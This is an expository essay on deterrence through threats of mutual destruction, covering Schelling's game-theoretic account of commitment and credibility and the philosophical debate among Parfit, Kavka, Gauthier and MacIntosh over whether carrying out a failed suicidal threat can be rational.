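# Deterrence by a Bomb That Would Destroy Both Sides

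## How a bomb that would destroy both sides can stop an attack

Deterrence is the attempt to keep someone from doing something by making them expect to end up worse off if they do it. Most deterrents do little harm to the side that uses them. A parking fine, for example, hurts the driver but has little effect on the city. In the unusual case of a bomb that would destroy both sides, a party about to lose arranges for the other's winning move to set off an explosion that kills them both, hoping this will prevent the move. Nuclear-armed states have lived with threats of roughly this kind since the 1950s. Philosophers and game theorists have studied simplified versions, and some artificial intelligence researchers have recently taken up the same theory.

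Once the opponent has made the winning move, setting off the bomb no longer prevents anything, and the defeated side would die as well as lose. An opponent who sees this has little reason to fear the threat. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, addresses how the threat can still work. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1956) worked out much of the answer in *An Essay on Bargaining*, using very little mathematics.

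### A threat with nothing behind it

A challenger could win by attacking a defender, who has a bomb and wants to prevent the attack. The challenger moves first and either holds back or attacks. After an attack, the defender either yields or detonates the bomb.

| Challenger | Defender | Challenger's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | has nothing to decide | 0 | 0 |
| attacks | yields | 10 | −10 |
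| attacks | detonates | −100 | −100 |

The payoffs in the table cover everything each side cares about, including any pride or desire for revenge. Both players know all the payoffs.

Backward induction solves a game like this from the last move to the first, assuming that each player will choose what is then best for it. The defender moves last. After an attack, it gets −10 if it yields and −100 if it detonates the bomb, so it yields. The challenger can predict this, so it expects 10 from attacking and 0 from holding, and it attacks. It can ignore any earlier threat by the defender to blow everything up, because the threat doesn't change the payoffs.

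The threat passes an older and weaker test, the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best reply to the other's. Suppose the challenger plans to hold and the defender plans to detonate if attacked. The challenger would set off the explosion by attacking, and the defender never has to carry out its threat, so neither can gain by changing its own plan alone. This pair of plans is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would not choose to detonate if the attack came. The subgame-perfect equilibrium, which the German economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, is stricter because it requires the plans to be best for every player at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. Only attack followed by yielding meets that requirement.

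Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces the stricter approach partly to Schelling's influence. Game theorists used to reduce a game with several stages to a single simultaneous choice of plans, which hides a problem with threats. Myerson observes that if a threat is valuable to a player only because it influences someone else, there is no general reason to expect the player to want to carry it out after the other has acted.

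The defender's announcement would not have this problem if yielding gave the defender −150 instead of −10. The defender would then freely choose to detonate, at −100, and telling the challenger so would be a warning, which is an announced response that would be worse for the other party but not for the one who announces it. A threat is an announced response that would be worse for both if the defender carried it out. Schelling made this distinction without using the word "warning". A person who says he will fight if attacked may only be reporting his own incentives, but one who threatens mutual harm that he would not want to inflict, before or after the event, needs more than words. A threat is credible if the other side has good reason to expect that it will be carried out, and in the base game the defender has no credible threat.

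### Giving up the option to yield

If we remove the line in the table where the defender yields, the challenger no longer wins by attacking. Attacking now gives it −100 and not attacking gives it 0, so it doesn't attack. The defender scores 0 instead of −10 because it no longer has the option to yield.

An extra option cannot hurt someone who is deciding alone, because they can ignore it. The option to yield hurt the defender because the challenger was counting on the defender to take it. Schelling described this paradox when he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he thought of the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself.

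A commitment is a step taken beforehand that removes the option of not carrying out a threat, or attaches a penalty to it. Schelling illustrates this with a house sale. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him. He is therefore not bluffing when he refuses to go above $16,000, and the seller can either accept that price or lose the sale.

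In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, Slantchev (2014) solves a crisis game in which two countries each decide whether to escalate. If both do, each scores −5. If only one does, it scores 1 and the other −1, and if neither does, both score 0. In the equilibrium that Slantchev considers the reasonable prediction, each country escalates with a probability of 20%, so both escalate 4% of the time, and each scores −0.2 on average. If the second country first destroys its own ability to back down, the first country's best reply is not to escalate, and the second scores 1.

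The most direct form of commitment is to leave oneself no way back. Hernán Cortés beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat. Schelling describes a person who visibly carries explosives on his body, set up so that any assault must destroy both him and the assailant. This, he remarks, may deter an assault much better than if the person kept any control over the explosives. The opponent then has the last chance to prevent the destruction, and Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which asks which party to an accident was last able to prevent it.

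American troops in Western Europe had a similar effect during the Cold War. They were too few to win a land war against the Soviet army, but an invasion would have had to kill many of them. Slantchev argues that the United States would then have been compelled to fight, even if it cared little for Europe itself. The troops' presence changed what the American government would want after an attack, which made its threat somewhat more like a warning.

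A defender can also make a threat more credible by handing the decision to somebody else. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist because it has a reputation to protect in future accidents. Slantchev mentions serious Cold War proposals to give the Germans direct control over NATO nuclear weapons in Europe, because the Germans could commit far more credibly than the Americans to using them against an invading army. Delegation fails if the opponent doesn't believe the decision has really been handed over. For example, a ruler used to absolute power may not accept that an American president cannot overrule Congress.

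Automation goes further by removing the human decision to retaliate. If nobody can stop the system once an attack has activated it, the threat is about as credible as a threat can be, provided the opponent knows about the system. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed something similar during the dispute over Berlin, saying that the rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out. However, an automatic system can also fire by mistake.

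Reputation works differently, since it leaves the defender able to yield but makes yielding more harmful. A government may accept heavy losses to defend a small ally because giving way would invite later challenges. In the base game, the harm from a lost reputation would have to exceed 90 before the defender preferred −100 to yielding. Slantchev says the method requires players who care enough about the future, a relationship expected to last, and a reputation that carries over from one dispute to another. These conditions are hard to meet even for ordinary threats. They are harder to meet for a threat of self-destruction, because the usual benefit of carrying out a threat is that people believe the next one, and a defender that has destroyed itself cannot make another. It would have to think a future without its reputation worse than no future. Reputation is therefore probably more useful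 for backing small threats than for backing a bomb.

Whatever the method, the commitment must still bind the defender after deterrence has failed. Suppose the challenger attacks anyway, perhaps by misjudgement, and the bomb is about to explode. Both sides would then want to disarm it, since this would improve the challenger's result by 110 and the defender's by 90. Schelling describes this stage, in which the threat has lost its purpose and would be carried out only because of the commitment. The house sale has the same weakness, because the seller could look for the third person and pay him a modest sum to cancel the bet. A challenger who foresees such an escape will attack and wait for the defender to use it. So any discretion the defender keeps, however sensible it looks, weakens the threat if the challenger can see it.

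The challenger must also learn of the commitment before it moves. If the defender wires the bomb in secret, the challenger still believes that it is playing the original game, attacks, and both score −100. Announcing the commitment after the challenger has irrevocably committed itself to attack does not help either. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by post, where an offer binds the writer on signature but reaches the other only days later. Each may have signed before the other's letter arrives, leaving them stuck with incompatible positions. The target of a threat can exploit the same requirement by being unreachable, as a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. This works only if the target is unreachable before the other side commits itself, because disbelieving a commitment that already binds does not protect the target.

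If both sides can commit, each has a reason to do so quickly. Slantchev gives the example of the summer of 1914, when the great powers' plans for calling up their armies were close to irreversible once begun. Germany's plan required an attack on Belgium within two days of the start of mobilisation, which left almost no time to reconsider. Committing makes a side's threat believable, but if both sides do it, neither may be able to back down.

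### How likely the explosion has to be

So far the bomb has either exploded for certain after an attack or not at all. Real commitments are seldom so clean. Fuses fail, agents disobey, and an opponent may suspect that the whole apparatus is a bluff. Let *a* be the probability that the bomb explodes after an attack, and suppose that otherwise the defender yields. The challenger's average payoff from attacking is then

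*a* × (−100) + (1 − *a*) × 10 = 10 − 110*a*.

Holding gives 0. The challenger does better to hold when 10 − 110*a* is below zero, that is, when *a* is greater than 10/110, or about 9.1%. Written generally, the probability has to exceed

gain / (gain + loss),

where the gain is what a successful attack adds to the challenger's position and the loss is what the explosion takes from it. The reasoning is that of a gambler who stands to win 10 or lose 100. He needs to be right more than ten times out of eleven.

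Deterrence depends on how likely the challenger thinks it is that the bomb is real and works. If the challenger puts that chance at one in ten, it should still hold back, even though it thinks the defender is very likely bluffing. But even a working bomb will not stop a challenger that puts the chance at one in twenty. A defender may therefore get by with an imperfect commitment when the disaster is large compared with the prize. If the challenger's loss from the explosion were 1,000 instead of 100, a probability just under 1% would be enough.

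The figure of 9.1% has little significance because it comes from invented payoffs. Slantchev does the same kind of calculation with a challenger who scores 10 by winning, −10 by backing off and −15 in a war. Backing off is nearly as bad as fighting for this challenger, so only a probability of war above 80% will deter it. The formula gives the same result, with a gain of 20 and a loss of 5. He also considers a tougher challenger whose score in a war is only −5. It would rather fight than back off, so even the certainty of war will not deter it. Mutual destruction deters only those who prefer the present state of affairs to being destroyed, and a challenger who believes it is doomed anyway does not meet that condition.

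In *Military Threats*, a book on coercion, Slantchev says a threat must do two things. It must persuade the opponent that violence is sufficiently likely if it does not comply, and it must make fighting unpleasant enough compared with the concession demanded. The formula includes both, and up to a point more of one makes up for less of the other. If the loss would be enormous, a small probability of violence can be enough to deter an attack, but the probability cannot be zero, as it was in the original game.

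### The explosion has to depend on the attack

The calculation took for granted that a challenger who holds is safe. Often that is not quite so. A bomb can go off by accident, or the challenger may suspect that the defender means to use it whatever happens. Let *h* be the probability of an explosion when the challenger holds. Holding is now worth −100*h* on average, and the challenger prefers it to attacking only if

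−100*h* > 10 − 110*a*, which means *a* > (10 + 100*h*) / 110.

| Chance of explosion if the challenger holds (*h*) | Chance needed after an attack (*a*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | more than 9.1% |
| 5% | more than 13.6% |
| 20% | more than 27.3% |
| 50% | more than 54.5% |

The gap between the two columns narrows as *h* rises, but it never closes while the challenger has any chance of survival. An attack must always remove more than one eleventh of the chance of survival the challenger would have had by holding.

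Suppose the gap closes, so that *a* equals *h*. Attacking then beats holding by (10 − 110*a*) + 100*a*, which is 10 × (1 − *a*), and this is positive whenever survival is possible. The 100 cancels out, and a million would too. A challenger that faces the same danger either way may as well attack, because if it survives it will have the prize. (If the explosion is certain either way, the challenger is indifferent, so the bomb still doesn't deter it.) However terrible the bomb is, it deters nobody unless an attack makes the explosion more likely. This dependence is called linkage, and the commitments described in the last few pages cannot deter an attack without it.

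Schelling makes the same point with a small game in which each of two players has two moves. The player who wants to deter the other gains nothing by committing to a single move in advance. It has to commit to a rule that sets one response if the other player takes the unwanted action and a different response if it does not. A defender irrevocably committed to detonating in every case deters no one, because the attacker cannot prevent the detonation by holding back.

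In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling writes that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if the threatener also promises, at least implicitly, not to destroy an enemy who complies. He applied this to surprise attack. A country that is very well equipped to strike first may frighten its rival into striking first, because the rival no longer believes that restraint will keep it safe. In the base game, this means the rival's estimate of *h* has gone up. Myerson adds that the promise can also lack credibility, because sparing an opponent who has complied may not be in the defender's short-run interest. His remedy is for the defender to have a reputation for restraint as well as resolve, and the adversary must understand the terms well enough to judge whether the defender is keeping to them.

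The defender has its own reason to keep *h*, the chance of an unprovoked explosion, low. Even when the bomb deters an attack, the defender loses 100*h* on average, while it would lose 10 by yielding. In this game the bomb stops being worth having once *h* reaches 10%.

Linkage also raises the question of what counts as an attack, because the challenger may be able to take the prize in small steps. Slantchev imagines the Soviet Union sending military advisers to East Germany, then tank brigades to train the local forces, then a division to keep order after some border incidents, each step too small to be an invasion, until West Berlin is lost. If the base game's attack has ten steps worth 1 each, a 1% chance of explosion is enough to deter any one of them, since the threshold is 1/101, slightly less than 1%. But if only the completed conquest can set off the bomb, the first nine steps carry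 no risk of explosion.

Schelling recommends attaching threats to visible acts, even incidental ones such as carrying weapons rather than using them, and answering each small step with a small punishment. A bomb that would destroy both sides can't deliver a small punishment, so its owner must either let the early steps pass or promise to destroy everything over a minor one. If the owner can still choose whether to set it off, the challenger will guess that the early steps will go unpunished.

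### Holding an opponent back, and hurting it

The defender in the base game wants the challenger not to do something, which is deterrence in the narrow sense. Compellence is the attempt to make an opponent do something, or undo what it has already done. Slantchev contrasts stopping North Korea from pursuing a nuclear programme with getting it to give up one that it has. The two differ partly in timing, because a deterrent threat can stay in place for as long as the opponent complies, while a compellent threat needs a deadline to prevent the opponent from putting off compliance for ever.

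A bomb meant to deter does not go off in the normal course of events, but one meant to compel the challenger to act will go off unless it is stopped in time. Suppose the challenger has already taken the prize and the defender wants it back. The defender has to start a clock that will set off the bomb if the challenger does nothing by a certain hour. Any fault in the clock, or in the message that the challenger has complied, then kills both of them.

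Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, as a wall or a strong army does, while deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker in return. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* draws a similar distinction between brute strength and the power to hurt. Strength is measured against the enemy's strength, and the two can cancel each other out, but the enemy's ability to hurt in return typically leaves one's own power to hurt intact. So a player who is about to lose, hopelessly outmatched on the battlefield, may be unable to make an attack fail but still able to punish it severely.

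A bomb that destroys the prize along with the players combines denial and punishment. Compared with a successful attack, the explosion takes away the 10 that the challenger came for, which is denial, and inflicts a further 100, which is punishment. Together these make up the 110 in the formula. Most of the deterrence comes from the punishment. If the bomb ruined the prize but hurt nobody, attacking would be worth 10 × (1 − *a*), which is never less than the 0 from holding, so the challenger would have no reason to hold back. If mounting the attack also reduced the challenger's payoff by 1, this bomb would deter it, but only if the probability of explosion were above 90%. Denial alone therefore has to be nearly certain unless a failed attempt leaves the challenger much worse off, while punishment on this scale can deter an attack with a one-in-ten chance of explosion.

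A punishment can deter a challenger even if it would hurt the defender more. Slantchev shows this at the end of his lecture with a simplified superpower crisis in which the United States has imposed a blockade and the Soviet Union must decide whether to run it. If the Soviets stay away, they score −2. If they run the blockade, the Americans can back down, scoring −15, or fight. Slantchev first scores war at −10 for each side, and the Soviets stay away. He then halves the Soviet loss to −5, so that war hurts the Americans twice as much, and the result is the same. The Americans would still fight, because −10 is better than −15. The Soviets compare only their own scores, so they still stay away, because −2 is better than −5.

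In this report's terms, Slantchev's Americans are giving a warning, because they would choose to fight once the blockade was broken. The argument also applies to a committed defender, who can no longer yield. Suppose the bomb is ten times worse for the defender, at −1,000, while the challenger's loss stays at 100. The challenger still gets −100 from attacking and 0 from holding back, so it holds back.

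The defender's own suffering does affect whether it would carry out the threat if it were still free to choose. Even if the bomb made the defender lose 11 and the challenger lose 100, the defender would not use it, because it would lose only 10 by yielding. Schelling made much the same observation in a 1956 footnote, using the example of a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one. He added that a threat is too large only if its size makes people stop believing it.

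## Parfit's island: is it rational to carry out a suicidal threat, or to ignore one?

A defender can also make a suicidal threat believable by becoming the kind of person who carries out threats. If the opponent can see this character, the defender needs no wired bomb or penalty for backing down. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit told a story about two people who share a desert island and a bomb. He used it to ask whether it is rational to act on a character that it was rational to acquire. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite view from Parfit in the same year, writing about nuclear deterrence, and partly retracted it ten years later.

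### Slavery, and a coconut

Both islanders are transparent, meaning each can see what the other is disposed to do, so neither can bluff. At first, both are also never self-denying, meaning neither does anything he believes will be worse for himself. Then the one who owns the bomb turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, even when doing so is worse for him. He otherwise still looks after his own interests, so he doesn't make a threat if he expects to lose by making it.

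In the case Parfit calls My Slavery, the owner now forces the other islander to work for him by regularly threatening to blow up the island. The slave can see that the owner would do it, and he obeys because a life of toil is better for him than death. The threat would stop working if the owner demanded so much that the slave's life was no longer worth living, because obeying would then be no better for him than dying.

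If the slave killed the owner, he would soon die too, because the bomb explodes unless the owner regularly dials a secret number. This protects the owner from murder without requiring anyone to make a decision, but it doesn't punish disobedience. If the slave refuses to work, the owner has to choose to destroy them both, and the slave obeys because he knows that the owner would.

The slave can escape by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to threats, even when he knows that refusing will be worse for him. Once the owner sees this change, he expects any threat to fail and knows that he would then carry it out and die, so he stops making threats. Parfit remarks that the owner was foolish not to threaten beforehand to disregard any such change. A slave who had not yet changed would have had to take that threat seriously, so the outcome depends on who commits first, as it does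 with other commitments.

| Owner of the bomb | Other islander | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| backs down if a threat fails | gives in to threats he believes | Nobody believes the owner's threats, so there is no slavery |
| backs down if a threat fails | ignores all threats | Threats achieve nothing, and the islanders live as equals |
| always fulfils threats | gives in to threats he believes | Slavery, and the bomb never explodes |
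| always fulfils threats | ignores all threats | The owner makes no threats, and the other is free, but a threat made by mistake kills both |

The mistake happens when the owner briefly forgets that the slave has changed. He wants a coconut the slave has just picked, and repeats his usual threat to blow them both to pieces. The slave refuses, and the owner blows up the island. Parfit named this episode Your Fatal Threat in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001).

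Becoming a threat-ignorer was still worth the risk. Suppose that death is worth 0 to the slave, slavery 10 and freedom 100, and let *r* be the chance that the owner makes a fatal slip. Changing is worth 100 × (1 − *r*) on average, which is better than 10 as long as *r* is below 90%. The slave has a strong reason to change because the owner has left him very little to lose. If a milder owner had left him a life worth 95, changing would be better only if the risk were below 5%.

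Parfit thought that in a world where everyone was transparent and never self-denying, each person would probably do best to become a threat-ignorer who also keeps promises. Threat-ignorers would avoid slavery, and promise-keepers would gain from agreements that nobody would offer to a known cheat. Computer programs that can read each other's code come closer to such a world than people do.

Parfit concluded that the slave's refusal to give up the coconut was irrational, even though it came from a character and a belief that the slave had good reason to acquire. Parfit applied the Self-interest Theory, on which an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for himself. By that standard, the slave was right to become a threat-ignorer and, if there was no other way to become one, to convince himself that ignoring threats is always rational. But when the owner demanded the coconut,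 the slave knew that he would die if he refused and lose a coconut if he gave in.

### Intending what it would be irrational to do

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka had found a similar problem in nuclear deterrence in 1978. He described a country that can prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate. The intention would very probably prevent the attack, and weighing the likely harms strongly favours having it. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill great numbers of people and prevent nothing. *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon, 1996) quotes Kavka's conclusion that it would be right for agents to form the intention, and that some agents could form it, but that rational and morally good agents could not.

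Intending something is different from wishing that one intended it. On Kavka's account, someone who rationally intends an act is disposed to do it because of the reasons she sees for doing it. A leader who sees overwhelming reasons against retaliating, and knows that she will still see them after an attack, cannot sincerely plan to retaliate unless she first makes herself less rational or less good. Kavka's paradox covers both morality and self-interest, but self-interest is enough to create it for the two players with the bomb, because retaliating would be bad for the retaliator.

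In 1983 Kavka posed a version of the problem without war or death, called the toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a day and do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, and the billionaire can reliably detect whether you have the intention. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's argument that you cannot win the money. By the time you would drink, you will already have the money or have lost it, so you will have no reason to drink, and the day of illness will be a reason not to. You know this in advance, so if you cannot intend to do something that you believe you will have no good reason to do, you cannot form the intention.

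In both the toxin puzzle and the bomb threat, the intention brings the benefit and the act brings only harm. But a person who takes the money and then drinks the toxin is still much better off overall. A defender who has to detonate the bomb has gained nothing from the threat, because the attack it was supposed to prevent has happened. Gauthier eventually decided that this difference was crucial.

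### Gauthier's first answer

In 1984 Gauthier agreed with Kavka that a rational person cannot intend to do something irrational. But he argued that forming the intention to retaliate can clearly be rational, so retaliating must be rational too.

Whether the intention pays is a matter of arithmetic. In the base game, let *q* be the probability of an attack if the defender doesn't intend to retaliate, and *p* the probability if it does. Without the intention, the defender yields when attacked and can expect −10*q*. With the intention, it detonates the bomb when attacked and can expect −100*p*. The intention is worth having if

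−100*p* > −10*q*, which means *p* < *q*/10.

The intention has to reduce the chance of an attack to less than a tenth of what it would otherwise be. A chance of 100% has to fall below 10%, and a chance of 50% has to fall below 5%. This calculation already includes the full harm of detonating whenever deterrence fails. A defender who only seemed to have the intention, and yielded after an attack, would do even better, with an average of −10*p*. Gauthier assumed that other people can see through us too well for this deceit to work reliably.

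Even if the intention to retaliate is rational, it is harder to show that the act is rational too. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) reconstructs Gauthier's argument that it is. An intention to retaliate deters an enemy only if it would probably lead to retaliation. A free and well-informed person who stayed rational would retaliate only if retaliating were rational. Since it is rational to have an intention that deters in this way, retaliating must be rational. MacIntosh remarks that this sounds like arguing that something must be true because you would benefit if it were.

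He finds a better version in Gauthier's proposal that rational people choose among dispositions as well as single acts. They adopt the disposition that offers them the best prospects and act on it unless circumstances differ from those they foresaw. An attack is not unforeseen, because the defender allowed for it when comparing *p* with *q*. Someone who reconsiders after the attack therefore counts the same bad outcome twice.

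The American philosopher David Lewis accepted that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but denied that this made retaliation rational. Gauthier replied that people who accept a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit answered that the policy requires only the intention, and that the actions are unwelcome side effects. A patient may be right to take a drug that causes nausea, but that doesn't make the nausea good for him. Levy reports that philosophers who object to Gauthier in this way often say we cannot "bootstrap" a rational act out of a rational intention when the act itself is self-destructive.

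Mark Vorobej, whose argument MacIntosh presents, grants Gauthier much more. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that an act is rational if it follows from the best disposition. Before an attack, the best disposition is to retaliate. After the attack, the intention to retaliate can no longer prevent anything, and keeping it leads to −100 while dropping it leads to −10. The best disposition is then not to retaliate, so by Gauthier's standard the rational act is to yield. Because the defender can foresee this, it is hard to see how it could have formed the intention.

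Gauthier could say that the defender should be the kind of agent who sticks to its dispositions. MacIntosh replies that the same problem arises with kinds of agent, because after a threat fails, it is better to be the kind who reconsiders. This objection seems to address Gauthier's view on its own terms more directly than Lewis's does, because it doesn't assume that we should judge acts one at a time by their consequences.

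### A disposition that has become fatal

Gauthier's aim was larger than defending nuclear deterrence. He wanted to show that it is rational to keep promises even when we would gain by breaking them, because trustworthy people benefit from agreements that others would never offer to a cheat. His argument relied on the claim that if a disposition is useful, it is rational to act on it. If that claim makes it rational to keep a promise we would gain by breaking, it should also make it rational to refuse the coconut. Parfit uses the island to test several versions of the claim.

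Gauthier's original principle, which Parfit labels (A), is that it is rational for someone to act on a disposition if he acquired it because he reasonably believed that it would make his life go better. The slave had good reason to believe this. According to (A), he should therefore refuse the coconut, although he knows that he will die as a result. Gauthier at first accepted this result, writing "We are unmoved."

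He later moved to a stricter principle, (B), which says that it is rational to act on a disposition only if we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. When the owner makes the fatal threat, the slave learns that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake, so under (B) he can rationally hand over the coconut.

Parfit then supposes that the slave would have died years ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps because he would have obeyed an order that turned out to be deadly. His disposition has given him extra years, so acquiring it did make his life go better, even if it kills him today. Under (B), he should again refuse and die. Parfit can see why someone who has gained from being trustworthy might feel bound to keep a promise that has become a burden, but he sees no sense in dying out of loyalty to a habit of ignoring threats.

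Parfit adds a rescue party, which has just landed on the beach, to meet the objection that death is no great loss to a slave. The slave knows that if he gives up the coconut, he will soon be free. Gauthier would have to agree that it is now rational for the slave to try to lose his disposition. Parfit argues that if it would be irrational to keep the disposition, it can hardly be rational to die by acting on it. If the disposition is too strong for the slave to overcome, that might excuse him from some kinds of criticism, but it doesn't make his refusal rational.

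The simplest repair is principle (C): it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better now. The slave's disposition is about to get him killed, so (C) doesn't imply that acting on it is rational. Parfit tests (C) with an example he calls Schelling's Case. A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man unlocks his safe. Giving in is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can see that threats are now useless, and the man is in no state to call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone.

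Taking the drug was rational, but while it lasts the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these crazy acts are rational because they convince the robber that the man is immune to threats. Parfit then changes the case so that the robber has watched the man take the drug and knows what it does, which means the crazy acts achieve nothing. The insanity is still useful, so according to (C) it is still rational to act on it, even when the man is deliberately defeating his own aims. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

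Gauthier would also lose his defence of keeping promises if he accepted principle (C). Being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating an agreement. Once the other side has done its part, someone who could break the promise quickly and secretly would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it. Under (C), whether an act is rational depends only on whether the disposition behind it is useful at the moment of acting, so breaking the promise would be rational.

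The rescue party example seems to answer the first two principles directly, because the only thing left in favor of acting on the disposition is its history. The robber argument is less decisive, because it depends on our refusing to call the crazy acts rational, and Gauthier had said that "rationality" was a technical term in this debate. Parfit replies that he was using the word in its ordinary sense, and that Gauthier cannot claim to correct our ordinary ideas merely by giving the word a new meaning.

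Gauthier had also argued that we would be better off if we accepted his view of rationality, since it would enable us to form useful intentions. Parfit replies that a useful belief may be false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but still false. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan posed a dilemma for Gauthier's earliest argument, which assumed the Self-interest Theory and used it to recommend his own. If the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict. If the Self-interest Theory is false, its recommendation gives us no reason to accept Gauthier's theory.

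### Why a failed threat differs from a promise

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew his defence of deterrence but kept much of what he had said about promises. He compares two situations on a farm. In one, my crops are ready next week and yours a fortnight from now, and each of us would do better with the other's help. You will help me only if you believe that I will help you in return. I am about to sell up and move to Florida, so I have no reputation to protect. If I sincerely assure you of my help and then give it, I do better than if I had harvested alone, though I would do better still if I took your help and left.

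In the other situation, we share a lane to the main road, and you propose to stop helping to maintain it. I threaten to let it fall into disrepair if you do. If you stop anyway and I carry out my threat, I end up with a ruined lane, which is worse for me than maintaining it alone. I would have been better off not making the threat.

Gauthier turns this difference into a test. It is rational to honour a commitment, even when breaking it would be better for you, if honouring it leaves you better off than if you had never made it. An assurance that brings help with the harvest passes this test. So does drinking the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. The defender's threat in the base game fails, because detonating scores −100, whereas without the threat the defender would have yielded and scored −10. Detonating is therefore irrational, and a rational defender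 who knows this cannot sincerely make the threat.

He also explains what he missed in 1984, when he treated an attack as something the defender had already allowed for. The defender made its threat because it believed that threatening was its best course, and the attack shows that this belief, however reasonable, was mistaken. If the defender detonated the bomb, it would be disregarding what it has just learned. A farmer whose neighbour has helped him because of his assurance has not learned that he was mistaken, because his plan has worked.

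Gauthier illustrates a drawback of the test with a risky promise. If you and I help each other, I have an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0. That averages 6.4, compared with 5 if we work alone, so I would like to promise my help. But if I am unlucky, keeping the promise leaves me with 0 instead of 5, and under the test I should break it. I can therefore sincerely promise only to help you if I am lucky. You would get 10 if I helped and 0 if I didn't, so this promise is worth 8 to you on average. You can get 9 by working alone, so you turn me down, and we both lose an exchange that would have been good for each of us on average.

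To recover some of these benefits, Gauthier allows a person to judge a commitment as part of a policy. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One round of retaliation may cost the firm more than it gains, but the firm can still be better off than if it had never had the policy. On this view, carrying out a failed threat is rational as long as the policy has left the person who adopted it better off overall.

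Gauthier makes an exception for what he calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. The disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained or might be expected to gain. A rational person would therefore not carry out such a threat, and so could not sincerely make it, even if making it would very probably have saved her from some great misfortune. He accepts losing that protection. He suggests that threats might have no place among fully rational people, and that the rational response to someone who makes them may be a policy of resisting threats. This is close to Parfit's advice to become a threat-ignorer.

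How much this rules out depends on how bad the disaster is. Suppose the defender's policy has already prevented *n* attacks, each of which would certainly have happened otherwise and lost it 10. If it detonates the bomb after one more attack, its total is −100. Without the policy, it would have yielded every time, for a total of −10 × (*n* + 1). The policy does better when *n* is greater than 9. On these figures, a defender with ten past successes should blow itself up if another attack comes. Gauthier avoids this conclusion only by supposing that no record of success could offset an apocalyptic disaster.

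The policy test also resembles principle (B), because both give credit for benefits the agent has already received. Parfit's story of the disposition that once saved the slave's life therefore seems to count against the policy test too. If a policy of ignoring threats had saved someone's life years ago, the test would apparently still require him to die over a coconut.

### Changing one's desires, or relying on one's temper

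Nobody in this dispute denies that it can be advantageous to be the kind of person who would retaliate. Little remains of the claim that this advantage alone makes retaliation rational after the threat has failed, since Gauthier himself gave it up for threats as large as the bomb. Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational person could adopt the retaliatory state of mind. Kavka thought not, and Gauthier came to agree about apocalyptic threats. Duncan MacIntosh and Frederick Kroon each try to show how one could.

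MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, first objects that Gauthier's later theory protects people from an unlikely disaster by exposing them to a certain one. Suppose an attack is certain if the defender makes no threat and has a 1% chance if the defender makes one. The defender loses 10 by refusing to threaten and an average of 1 by threatening. Gauthier's theory is supposed to help people's lives go well, yet it seems to recommend refusing to threaten, which is the worse bet.

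He also argues that the theory contradicts itself. The defender would gain by having itself brainwashed into wanting revenge, because its threat would then be sincere. Gauthier's theory requires it to do what is to its advantage, but also forbids the intention that the brainwashing would produce. Parfit would not see a contradiction here, because he holds that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, as the man with the robber did. Levy argues that Gauthier never ruled this possibility out.

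MacIntosh proposes that the defender should change what it wants before it makes the threat. At first it wants as little harm as possible. It should still want this afterward, except that if it had to threaten someone to make an attack less likely and that person attacked anyway, it should want to retaliate more than to limit the harm. Changing its desires this way serves the original desire because it makes an attack less likely, and retaliating if the attack comes serves the new one. On this view, a rational person never has to act against the desires she has at the time.

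In the base game, this would mean raising the defender's payoff for detonating from −100 to above −10. Its threat would then be a warning. The change also avoids the problem Vorobej found. After an attack, the defender would not want to return to its old disposition, because returning would be a loss by its new standards.

MacIntosh relies on a view he associates with David Hume, that desires are not rational or irrational in themselves and that reason only finds the means to satisfy them. Someone who thinks some things are objectively bad to want will not accept this, because pointless slaughter would be among the worst of them. It is also unclear how a person's desires would change. MacIntosh claims that a fully rational person would need no drug or hypnotist, because her desires would change by themselves, just as people start to want the means to an end once they see that the means will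 work. But people normally stop wanting a means when it stops serving its end, and the desire to retaliate would have to outlast the usefulness of retaliation. The comparison therefore supports MacIntosh less than he needs.

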